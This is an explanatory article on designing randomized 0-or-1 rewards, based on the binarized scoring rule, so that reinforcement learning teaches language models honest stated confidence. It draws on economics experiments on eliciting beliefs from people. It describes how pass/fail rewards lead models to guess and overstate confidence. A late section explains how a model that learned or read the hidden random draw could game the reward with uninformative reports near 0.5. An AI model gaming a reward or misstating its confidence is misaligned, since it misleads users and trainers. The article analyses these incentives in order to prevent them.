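# Randomized pass/fail rewards that are proper in expectation: teaching honest confidence with reinforcement learning

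## Why pass/fail rewards do not teach honest confidence

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as math problems with known solutions or code that must pass a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. According to the course slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 3*, developers trained reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 this way.

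People who use a model often want to know how likely its answer is to be right. The model can give a stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1, next to its answer, but a pass/fail reward doesn't depend on that number. A randomized binary reward is one way to fix this. The reward is still 0 or 1, but it is drawn at random, with odds that depend on both the stated confidence and the result of the check. With the right odds, a model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being correct.

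To understand the fix, we first need to see what the ordinary pass/fail reward does to a model, and following one training step helps.

### One question, eight answers

For example, a model might attempt a counting problem eight times, reasoning separately each time. The correct answer is 153. Three attempts reach it, so the check gives those a 1 and the other five a 0. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the three passing attempts more likely and the five failing ones less likely. Training repeats this over thousands of questions.

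The rule behind the change is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is the question, y is the text the model writes, π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y given x, and θ is the model's parameters. R is the reward, and J is the average reward that training tries to raise. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that makes y more likely. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the size of the factor in front of this term determines how much the parameters move, and its sign determines whether y becomes more or less likely.

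The remaining term, b, is the baseline, which the algorithm subtracts from every reward. With b = 0, the algorithm pushes the three passing answers up and does not push the five failing ones. This is correct on average but very noisy. The baseline is usually the mean reward of the group, here 3/8, so a passing answer counts 5/8 and a failing one −3/8.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward does not change the average update, provided that b does not depend on the particular answer it applies to. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's own texts is zero. Multiplying that average by a constant b still gives zero, so the baseline only reduces noise in the updates.

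The plain group mean breaks that condition slightly, because it includes each answer's own reward. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard fix, which is to compare each answer with the mean of the others. In the example, a passing answer then counts 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 and a failing one −3/7. These are the earlier numbers times 8/7, so the fix only rescales the step. The widely used algorithm GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is less harmless.

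### Where the stated confidence drops out

Now suppose the model has to write a confidence q after each answer, while the reward stays as it was. Write a for the result of the check and p for the chance that the answer passes. The expected reward is

E[R] = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

and q is nowhere in it. A model that writes 0.99 next to a coin-flip answer earns the same as one that writes 0.50. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) treats any reward of this kind as a pair of functions of the confidence, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. In those terms the pass/fail reward is the constant 1 paired with the constant 0.

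Here p means the chance that an answer passes, given everything the model can tell about the question. If the model correctly answers 60 in 100 of the questions that look alike to it, then p = 0.6 for each of them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains in a footnote that the objective probability is 0 or 1 once the answer is written, but a predictor with limited information and computation can still be uncertain.

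The policy gradient leads to the same place. Once the answer is on the page, a is settled, and it acts as a constant multiplier on the gradient of whatever the model writes next. That gradient averages to zero, for the same reason that the baseline is harmless. Given the answer, then, pass/fail training puts no average push on the confidence that follows it, up or down. (If the model writes its confidence before the answer, the reward favors whichever opening leads to more correct answers. That has nothing to do with honesty either.)

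Training with a pass/fail reward can still change the model's stated confidence. The same parameters produce both the answer and the confidence, so training on the answers can shift the confidence as a side effect, and the reward has no term to correct the shift. In practice, confidence tends to rise. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports one run in which the average confidence of the open model Qwen3-8B rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

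### Guessing always pays

A pass/fail reward also actively discourages models from saying "I don't know", a cruder way to express doubt than a confidence number. An abstention does not match the reference answer, so it earns 0. A guess with probability p of being correct earns p on average, so guessing is better rewarded than abstaining even when p is 0.02.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*). They consider a test-taker facing a grader that gives every response 0 or 1, gives every abstention 0, and gives at least one response 1. The test-taker may have any beliefs about which response that is. Because there are finitely many possible responses and at least one is certain to score 1, the test-taker's probabilities that each response scores 1 must add up to at least 1. Some response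 therefore has a probability above zero, so its expected score is higher than the 0 for abstaining, however unsure the test-taker is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a multiple-choice test, where a wild guess might be right but a blank is sure to score zero.

Kalai and colleagues have a vivid case of what this does to rankings. They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

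| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-5-mini has lower accuracy than o4-mini, although o4-mini is wrong more than three times as often. When the prompt told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy without that prompt therefore seems to come from declining to guess rather than from being less able to answer.

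This argument is about benchmarks, but Kalai and colleagues connect it to training by noting that developers choose data, algorithms and finished models by their headline scores. Only one of the ten popular evaluations they examined gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. The connection is more direct in RLVR, where the 0-or-1 grade is the reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that standard RLVR makes models into "good test-takers" rather than "honest communicators", since guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever p is above zero. The paper describes the usual reward as +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and with those numbers the claim holds only if "I don't know" also gets −1. If it got 0, guessing would have the higher expected reward only when p is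 above 0.5.

Training need not end at the behavior with the highest expected reward, but there is decent evidence that comparing expected rewards helps predict where it ends. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained small models with a guaranteed reward for an unchecked reply, such as "I don't know", and a larger reward for an attempt that passes a check. The simple prediction is that a model will keep making attempts if their average reward at the start of training exceeds the guaranteed reward. In seven conditions covering logic puzzles, code and grade-school math, no run that started above this threshold ended with the model abandoning its attempts. Attempts also survived in some runs that started slightly below the threshold, because they got better during training. Under a plain pass/fail reward, "I don't know" earns zero, so every attempt with any chance of passing is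 above the threshold.

The obvious remedy is to reward abstaining or penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues favor this for evaluations, with the penalty stated in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and an abstention scores 0. A guess with probability p of being correct then has expected value p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, answering is worthwhile only above 75%. This works, but a model that follows the incentive perfectly reveals only whether its p is above or below 0.75, so 0.76 looks the same as 0.99. Eliciting p itself requires a reward that depends on the confidence the model reports.

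### What makes a stated confidence good

The usual standard is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out correct. Kalai and colleagues take their definition from the statistician A. P. Dawid, whose example was a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

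Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into a single figure. Sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · | accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin |

Damani and colleagues use ten bins. Four are enough for an invented example with 100 answers:

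| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.14. This model is overconfident when its confidence is high and slightly underconfident when it is lowest.

ECE is a reasonable diagnostic but would make a terrible reward. The model in the table got 63 of 100 answers right. If it had stated a confidence of 0.63 for every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to tell which answers to trust. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence also has an ECE of zero. ECE is also impractical as a reward because it is computed over a whole set of answers, whereas the policy gradient requires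 a reward for each one.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule S(q, a) grades a single forecast using the stated confidence q and the outcome a. The rule is proper if no report does better on average than q = p, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Scores can be rewards to maximize or errors to minimize. The ones below are errors, so lower is better.

The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared error (q − a)². That it is strictly proper takes two lines to show:

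E[(q − a)²] = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's reported confidence q does not affect p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the question. The other part, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. It is the average penalty for misstating confidence. Overstating by 0.1 adds only 0.01, while overstating by 0.3 adds 0.09.

On the invented forecasts, the Brier score distinguishes between sets of confidences that ECE scores the same. The original confidences have an average Brier score of 0.2455, where lower is better. Replacing them all with 0.63 improves the score to 0.2331, because the originals were so far off. Replacing each with its bin's actual accuracy (0.75, 0.60, 0.55 or 0.40) improves it further, to 0.2205. Both replacements have an ECE of zero, even though the constant 0.63 is uninformative.

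The other standard choice is the logarithmic score,

S(q, a) = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

which charges −log q when the answer is right and −log(1 − q) when it is wrong. The derivative of its expected value with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is again at q = p and only there. The two scores part ways at the extremes. A wrong answer at confidence 0.99 costs 4.6 under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms), one at 0.9999 costs 9.2, and there is no upper limit. The Brier score never charges more than 1.

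Not every sensible-looking score is proper. Absolute error, |q − a|, seems if anything more natural than squared error: the penalty is just the distance between what the model said and what happened. Its expected value is

E[|q − a|] = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

This expected error is a straight line in q, so it is lowest at one end. If p is above one half, the best report is 1, and if p is below one half, the best report is 0. (At exactly one half, every report does equally well.) *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of a forecasting course by Zhang and Ding, gives the same example as a reward. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance of snow, and who earns as many points as the probability placed on what happens, should announce 100%. The honest report of 0.6 has an average error of 0.48, while the false report of 1.0 has an average error of only 0.40. Under the Brier score, where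 lower is better, the same two reports have average scores of 0.24 and 0.40, so the honest report does better.

A trainer who wants honest confidence must therefore choose the score carefully, but suitable ones have long been known. The simplest approach is to use the score itself as the reward, though this makes the reward a decimal number instead of a pass or fail. Under the Brier score, for example, a model that states 0.7 loses 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, and these losses change with the stated confidence. The remaining question is whether a reward that is always 0 or 1 can also make q = p the best report.

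## How a random draw turns a score into a pass/fail reward

A reward that is always 0 or 1 can make honest confidence the best report, but only with the help of chance. Imagine a training program that uses no chance at all. It takes the stated confidence q and the result of the check a, applies a fixed rule, and pays 0 or 1. For any given q, the rule can treat right and wrong answers in only four ways:

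| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | p |
| 0 | 1 | 1 − p |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

No fixed rule can make 0.6 the only best report on a question where the model's true chance p of being right is 0.6, and also make 0.9 the only best report on a question where p is 0.9. Under a fixed rule, a reported confidence earns a 1 always, only when the answer is right, only when it is wrong, or never, so its expected reward is 1, p, 1 − p or 0. Since p is larger than 1 − p on both questions, these four values rank in the same order on both, and the two questions have the same best reports.

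A fixed rule can reveal at most which side of one half p lies on. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, analyze such a rule, which pays 1 if the forecaster reports at least one half and the event happens, or reports less than one half and it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.75 earns the same from reporting 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. The ordinary pass/fail reward reveals even less, because every q falls in the second row of the table. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* correctly classes it as weakly proper, but the honest report is among the best only because all reports earn the same.

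Forecasting contests with a single prize have the same problem, since each forecaster either wins or doesn't. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that no contest without randomness can make honesty strictly best, because a contest has finitely many possible winners while each forecaster has infinitely many possible reports. They also show that a proper score can stop rewarding honesty when it decides a single prize. For example, two forecasters believe that an event has a chance of 0.8 and 0.9 respectively, and the prize goes to the better Brier score. If both are honest, the forecaster at 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting something above 0.9 instead, she would win whenever it happens, raising her estimated chance of winning to 80%. Their remedy is to adjust the scores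 so that they add up to 1 and use them as the forecasters' chances in a lottery for the prize.

The remedy also works for a single model with no rivals.

### Building the reward

The reward needs four steps:

1. The model writes an answer and a confidence q.
2. The check returns a, which is 1 or 0.
3. The training program draws a random number U, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
4. The program pays 1 if (q − a)² is below U, and 0 otherwise.

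Hossain and Okui (2009) designed this rule in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* to pay people in experiments, with a fixed sum of money in place of the 1. The person wins the money if the draw is above (1 − q)² when the event happens, or above q² when it doesn't.

The proof is short. A uniform draw exceeds a number z between 0 and 1 with probability 1 − z. Once q and a are settled, the chance of a 1 is therefore

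P(R = 1 | q, a) = 1 − (q − a)²

The answer is right with probability p, so averaging over a gives

E[R] = p · [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) · [1 − q²]

= 1 − E[(q − a)²]

= 1 − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last line uses the earlier split of the Brier score. Only the (q − p)² term depends on the report, so the honest report is the only one with the highest chance of a reward of 1.

For a question with p = 0.7, the chances are:

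| Stated confidence | Chance of a 1 if right | Chance of a 1 if wrong | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The last row is the ordinary pass/fail reward. A model that always claims certainty gets a 1 for every right answer and a 0 for every wrong one, with or without the draw. It loses nine percentage points by always claiming certainty.

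If a model can state only whole percentages, or only tenths, the best report is the allowed value closest to p, because it minimizes (q − p)². *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that, for a wide class of rewards that also give credit for correct answers, the best report is the allowed value just above or just below p.

The reward so far scores only the model's confidence. A model that states a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 1 exactly when its answer is wrong, so it could get that reward every time by answering wrong on purpose. The trainer therefore has to reward correct answers as well.

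### Where the incentive comes from

At a stated confidence of 0.7, the squared error is 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. When U is below 0.09, which happens in 9% of draws, the reward is 0 either way. When U is above 0.49, which happens in 51% of draws, the reward is 1 either way. In the other 40%, the model gets the plain pass/fail reward, which is 1 only if the answer is right. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the overall chance of a reward of 1 is 0.51 + 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.79, as in the table.

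Claiming more confidence trades away free wins. If the model raises q by a small amount d, about 2qd of the draws that used to be free wins now require a right answer. That costs 2qd(1 − p). At the other end, about 2(1 − q)d of the draws that used to be certain losses now pay if the answer is right, which gains 2(1 − q)dp. The difference is

2(1 − q)dp − 2qd(1 − p) = 2d(p − q)

Below p, more confidence is worth claiming. Above p, it costs more than it brings in. (For confidence below one half, the middle range pays for wrong answers instead of right ones, but the same calculation goes through.)

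The model has an incentive to report honestly only on average over the draws of U, when it has to choose q without knowing the value of U. For any single value of U, the rule is one of the fixed rules that cannot create this incentive.

### A weighted coin does the same job

A trainer can also skip the comparison by computing the score S = 1 − (q − a)² and setting the reward to 1 with probability S and 0 otherwise. If the model states 0.7 and the answer is wrong, the reward has a 51% chance of being 1.

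This is the same reward. The distribution of a variable that can only be 0 or 1 is determined by its chance of being 1, which is also its mean. Two such variables with the same mean therefore have the same distribution, including the same variance. The two draws also work the same way, because U exceeds (q − a)² exactly when 1 − U is below S, and 1 − U is itself a uniform random number. Code for a weighted coin usually checks whether a uniform random number is below the chance of heads.

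*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) uses the coin for a different purpose. It studies an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and counts each option's successes and failures. Counting works only if the rewards are 0 or 1. To handle rewards anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper adds a coin flip whose chance of success equals the reward received. The flip doesn't change an option's average reward, so the analysis of the 0-or-1 case also applies here.

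A similar argument applies to language model training. Once the model has written a text, q and a are fixed, and they affect the draw only by setting its odds. The reward R in the policy gradient therefore averages to S for that text, so the average update is the same as if the trainer had used S itself as the reward, though individual updates are noisier. This argument requires a baseline that excludes the answer's own reward, and it doesn't hold exactly if the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation.

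It also shows that a trainer who can use decimal rewards doesn't need the draw to get honesty. Economists had a different reason for using it. Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that no payment rule without a random draw can guarantee honest reports when the experimenter doesn't know how a person feels about risk. This problem doesn't arise for a training algorithm that raises average reward, so RLVR needs the draw only to keep the reward at 0 or 1.

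### Using other scores

Nothing in the construction is special to squared error. Schlag and van der Weele give a recipe for any score with a lowest possible value A and a highest possible value B, written so that higher is better. The experimenter draws a number uniformly between A and B and pays the prize if the draw is no higher than the score. The chance of winning is then

(S(q, a) − A) / (B − A)

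Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive constant do not change which report has the highest expected value, so if the original score is strictly proper, the 0-or-1 reward is too.

Some scores already run from 0 to 1, such as the spherical score, which Damani and colleagues list. In its higher-is-better form, it is q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) for a right answer and (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) for a wrong one. With p = 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 passes 76.2% of the time, a report of 0.5 passes 70.7% of the time, and a report of 1 passes 70% of the time.

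A and B must be constants. Witkowski and colleagues warn against dividing each forecaster's score by the sum of everyone's scores in their contests. The sum can differ between outcomes, so a forecaster gains by shifting her report toward the less likely outcome. Taking A and B from the scores in the current batch would risk the same kind of problem, so the limits should come from the formula for the score.

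The range of the draw matters too. Hossain and Okui allow a draw from 0 up to any number that the error can never exceed. If a trainer uses the squared error but draws U between 0 and 2, then with p = 0.7 the honest report wins 89.5% of the time and a report of 0.5 wins 87.5%. The honest report is still best, but its lead has shrunk from four percentage points to two, because half of the draws are above 1 and the model wins those whatever it reports.

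Too narrow a range is much worse. With draws between 0 and 0.5, the honest report wins 82% of the time when right and 2% when wrong, for an average of 58%. A report of 1 wins 70% of the time. The chance of winning can't go below zero, so once the squared error exceeds 0.5, further overconfidence doesn't reduce it.

### Clipping the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score's penalty for a confident wrong answer has no limit, so the score doesn't fit in any finite range. The trainer has to cap the penalty before turning the score into a 0-or-1 reward.

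The usual cut is on the confidence. The program picks a small number ε, treats any q below ε as ε, and treats any q above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained language models this way with ε = 0.001, then rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. They paid the score directly as a number, but adding 1 and halving it would turn it into the chance of a 1. (Anyone copying their reward should follow their description. The formula they print for wrong answers still allows the logarithm of zero, apparently because of a misprint.)

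Clipping gives all reports beyond the cut the same score. With ε = 0.001, a model with p = 0.9999 earns the same from stating 0.999, 0.9999 or 1. The honest report is still optimal, but others tie with it, so the score is proper but not strictly proper at the ends. Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the effect is minor when ε is small. It hardly matters in their experiments, because the model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10 and only 0 and 10 are clipped.

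On that scale, the cut does affect what a 10 means. The program treats a 10 as 0.999, so the logarithmic score makes it a better report than 9 only when

p · log(0.999/0.9) + (1 − p) · log(0.001/0.1) > 0

which works out to p above about 0.978. Under the Brier score, the switch from 9 to 10 comes at 0.95, halfway between them. A 10 from a model that follows the logarithmic score is therefore a stronger claim than a 10 from one that follows the Brier score.

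It might seem best to make ε as small as possible. With a random 0-or-1 reward, however, a small ε has a price. The full range of the clipped score is log((1 − ε)/ε), and the trainer has to divide by it to get a probability. The smaller ε is, the larger this range, and the less any ordinary misreport changes the chance of a 1. For p = 0.7, the lead of the honest report over a report of 0.5 is:

| Score | Range before rescaling | Lead of 0.7 over 0.5 |
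|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 4.0 points |
| Logarithmic, ε = 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.8 points |
| Logarithmic, ε = 0.001 | 6.9 | 1.2 points |
| Logarithmic, ε = 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.9 points |

The clipped logarithmic score gives a weaker incentive than the Brier score in the middle of the scale, and a cut-off that allows more extreme probabilities weakens it further.

The comparison reverses near certainty. When p = 0.999, reporting honestly instead of reporting 0.99 raises the chance of a reward of 1 by (0.009)² under the Brier score, which is less than one in 10,000. Under the logarithmic score with ε = 0.0001, the gain is about seven in 10,000. Both gains are tiny, but the second is about nine times the first. A trainer who cares about the difference between one error in 100 and one in 1,000 therefore has some reason to prefer the logarithmic score, but a cut at ε = 0.01 would remove that reason.

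### Keeping the draw independent and hidden

The proof assumes that U is uniform regardless of what the model writes or what the check returns. Hossain and Okui state this assumption and follow it in their procedure. The person reports, the outcome occurs, and then the experimenter draws the number independently of both.

If the draw depended on the outcome, the odds of passing would no longer match the score. For example, if low values of U were more common when answers were wrong, wrong answers would fail more often than the formula specifies, and the best report would no longer be p. A program could create such a link by accident, for instance by seeding its random number generator from the text of the answer. Ordinary computer-generated random numbers work as long as the seed is unrelated to the answer.

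It is just as important that the model can't know U when it chooses q. If it knew that U would be 0.3, it could report 0.5. The squared error would be 0.25 whether the answer was right or wrong, and since 0.25 is below 0.3, the model would be certain to pass. Any report between about 0.452 and 0.548 would also guarantee a pass, whatever the model's true chance of being right.

This is not a rare piece of bad luck. A report of 0.5 is a certain win whenever U is above 0.25, which is three-quarters of the time. For smaller values of U, the model can state 1 if p is above one half and 0 if it is below, and win with whichever probability is larger. On a question with p = 0.7, a model that always knew U would get a 1 in

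0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 92.5%

of cases, against 79% for honesty. Most of its stated confidences would be 0.5, and the rest would show only which side of one half p was on.

A program can draw its random numbers at any time, even all of them before training starts, as long as nothing the model can read or remember reveals them. It should not put them in the prompt or in a file that a model with coding tools could open.

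Training often goes through the same questions several times, and a programmer might store one U with each question to make runs reproducible. This does no harm on the first pass, because the model can't tell a question with U = 0.3 from one with U = 0.8. Over many passes, though, reports near 0.5 keep earning the reward on the question with U = 0.3, and a model that recognizes the question could learn to give them there, whatever its real chance of being right. It is hard to say in advance how much a real model would memorize this way, but drawing a new U each time a question comes up avoids the problem with little extra work. A fixed seed for the whole run still makes the experiment reproducible.

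## What economists learned from paying people this way

Economists needed the random draw because people dislike risk. Suppose an experimenter pays a forecaster $20 × [1 − (q − a)²], where a is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster believes the chance is 0.7. Suppose also that x dollars are worth √x to her, a standard way to express that each extra dollar matters less than the last. Three of her options are:

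| Stated probability | Payment if it happens | Payment if not | Average payment | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 | 3.873 |
| 0.65 | $17.55 | $11.55 | $15.75 | 3.952 |
| 0.70 | $18.20 | $10.20 | $15.80 | 3.944 |

She would earn the most on average by reporting her true belief of 0.7, but she prefers to report 0.65. That costs her five cents on average and narrows the gap between her two possible payments from $8 to $6. Her best report is about 0.653. If she valued money logarithmically, which implies a stronger dislike of risk, it would be about 0.62. An experimenter who sees a report of 0.65 can't tell whether she believes 0.65 or believes 0.7 and is lowering her report.

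### Why two prizes are enough

Now suppose the forecaster can receive only a better prize A or a worse prize B. If P is her chance of getting A and u is her utility, then her expected utility is

P · u(A) + (1 − P) · u(B) = u(B) + P · [u(A) − u(B)]

This is linear in P. The shape of her utility curve between the two prizes doesn't matter, because she never receives an amount in between. She wants the highest chance of winning A, and the randomized reward gives her that chance when she reports q = p.

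Hossain and Okui show that the argument holds for anyone who always prefers a higher chance of the better prize, even if that person doesn't maximize expected utility. Under prospect theory, a psychological model in which people distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently, the argument also requires that losing not feel like a gain, so they advise against a consolation prize.

The rule fails if the forecaster has her own stake in the event. Suppose a flood would ruin a farmer's crop, making the prize worth twice as much to her if the flood happens. She then maximizes 2p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²), and her best report is 2p/(1 + p). If she thinks a flood has a 50% chance, her best report is 67%.

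### From lottery tickets to the binarized scoring rule

The idea of paying people in chances to win is much older than its use in eliciting beliefs. *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) traces it to a 1961 paper by Smith. In 1979, Roth and Malouf proposed paying experimental subjects in lottery tickets.

Allen applied the idea to probabilities in 1987. His forecaster wins if the event happens and her stated probability, q, is above a random number that tends to be low, or if the event doesn't happen and q is below a random number that tends to be high. He chose the two distributions so that her chance of winning equals her score under the squared-error rule. According to Erkal and colleagues, McKelvey and Page were the first to use lottery payments in a belief experiment, in 1990.

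In 2009 Karni published a different mechanism, which Grether and Holt had each suggested earlier in less formal terms. The experimenter draws a random threshold. If the forecaster's stated probability is above the threshold, she wins if the event happens. If it is at or below the threshold, she instead gets a lottery whose chance of winning equals the threshold.

Working independently, Hossain and Okui circulated their version in the same year as Schlag and van der Weele, and both papers came out in 2013. Schlag and van der Weele extended Allen's method. Hossain and Okui based their rule on the prediction error, so it can also elicit a mean, a median or a whole distribution, given a suitable error measure.

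*Paired-Uniform Scoring* (Wilson and Vespa, 2016) describes a method that avoids the awkwardness of explaining squared errors to the public. The experimenter draws two independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins if her reported probability q is above at least one of them when the event happens, or below at least one when it doesn't. She therefore loses with probability (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so her chances of winning are the same as before. The paper also gives a version for surveys that needs only two ten-sided dice and a choice among eleven ranges of probability.

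The words "at least one" are essential. Wilson and Vespa's sample instructions use the phrase "larger than either of the two draws", which some readers could take to mean both. Under that reading, the chance of winning is pq² + (1 − p)(1 − q)², and the best report is always 0 or 1. With p = 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 would win 37% of the time, and a report of 1 would win 70% of the time. A programmer who typed "and" instead of "or" would create the same incentive to exaggerate.

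### Does it work on people?

Hossain and Okui tested their rule on 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students saw how many balls of each color were in an urn of 100 and stated the chance that a random draw would give a certain color. After ten practice rounds, each student played one paid round under the binarized rule and one under the ordinary quadratic rule. Students won 600 yen or lost 200 under the binarized rule, while the quadratic rule paid 600 yen minus 800 times the squared error. An honest report had the same expected payment under both rules.

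Reports were more accurate under the binarized rule, with a mean squared distance from the true chances of 106 squared percentage points, against 170 under the quadratic rule. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of 10.3 and 13.0 points, a difference of less than three. Hossain and Okui describe the reports as about 8 points closer to the truth, but 8 is the square root of the difference between 170 and 106. More risk-averse students distorted their reports more under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized one, as one would expect if risk aversion caused the distortion.

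In a companion experiment in Hong Kong, 62 students estimated a company's earnings from ten forecasts. In that task, a risk-averse person has no reason to distort a report even under the quadratic rule, and the two rules did about equally well.

Each student in the Hokkaido experiment used both rules, which might have let them guess what the experimenters were testing. Erkal and colleagues therefore had each of 120 students in Melbourne use only one rule. When the true chance was not one half, risk-averse students' reports were off by an average of 9 points under the binarized rule and 15 under the quadratic rule. For the other students, the difference between the rules was not statistically significant.

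This is decent evidence that the binarized rule is better than the quadratic rule for risk-averse people, but it doesn't show that people report honestly under it. The true chances in these Melbourne rounds were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%, which are on average 32.5 percentage points away from 50%. Under the binarized rule, the risk-averse students' reports were only 25 points away on average, so they were still shading toward the middle even though the rule removes the reason theory gives for doing so.

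### Explaining the incentives made people less truthful

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found out how much of this shading the incentives themselves cause. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the exact chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to state that chance. An honest answer only required repeating the number. The prize was $8, and every group learned that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning it. The groups differed in what else they learned:

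| What participants learned about the payment | False reports |
|---|---|
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance of winning | 21.7% |
| Also a verbal description of the rule | 24.5% |
| Also the chance of winning for every possible report | 41.5% |
| All of this, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |

Showing people the actual incentives almost doubled the rate of false reports. The extra errors were mostly shifts toward 50%. When the true chance was not 50%, 28.3% of reports shifted toward it in the group that saw the chances of winning, compared with 5.8% in the group that learned only that accuracy was best. Another group saw its chances of winning only after each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

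Some participants seem to have shifted their reports toward the middle because they wanted a decent chance of winning whatever happened. A report of 50% wins three-quarters of the time whether or not the event occurs, and several participants gave this as their reason for staying there. The calculator reduced the shift, so others probably had trouble combining the two chances into one. Risk aversion doesn't explain the errors, since participants' attitudes to risk did not predict them.

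Mistakes also cost people very little. When the true chance is 80%, saying 70% lowers the chance of winning from 84% to 83%. With an $8 prize, that costs eight cents on average.

Danz and colleagues then removed the question about beliefs. They asked 162 people to choose one of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, and told them the chance that the red ticket would count. The pairs had the same odds as the binarized rule. Most people failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and errors toward the middle were again the most common.

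The same distortion can change a study's conclusions. In an online experiment on competition, Danz and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to have come first in a group of four. When participants weren't given details of the payment rule, men rated their chances 15 points higher than women with similar scores did. When they were given the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

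The lottery is probably not the cause, because explaining the ordinary quadratic rule also increased false reports, from 25.6% to 39.2% for chances other than one half. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found the same kind of effect for a threshold mechanism like Karni's. The Pittsburgh team's review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

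There has been little independent replication. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the shift toward the middle, but they reanalyzed the original data. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment with 140 planned participants but ended up with eight, far too few to draw conclusions from. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule, a threshold mechanism and asking with no reward for accuracy, and found that the two incentive schemes took significantly more mental effort.

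For experiments on people, then, it seems sensible to tell participants that honesty is the best strategy and leave out the table of odds. Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with this advice because the incentives themselves are supposed to make people honest.
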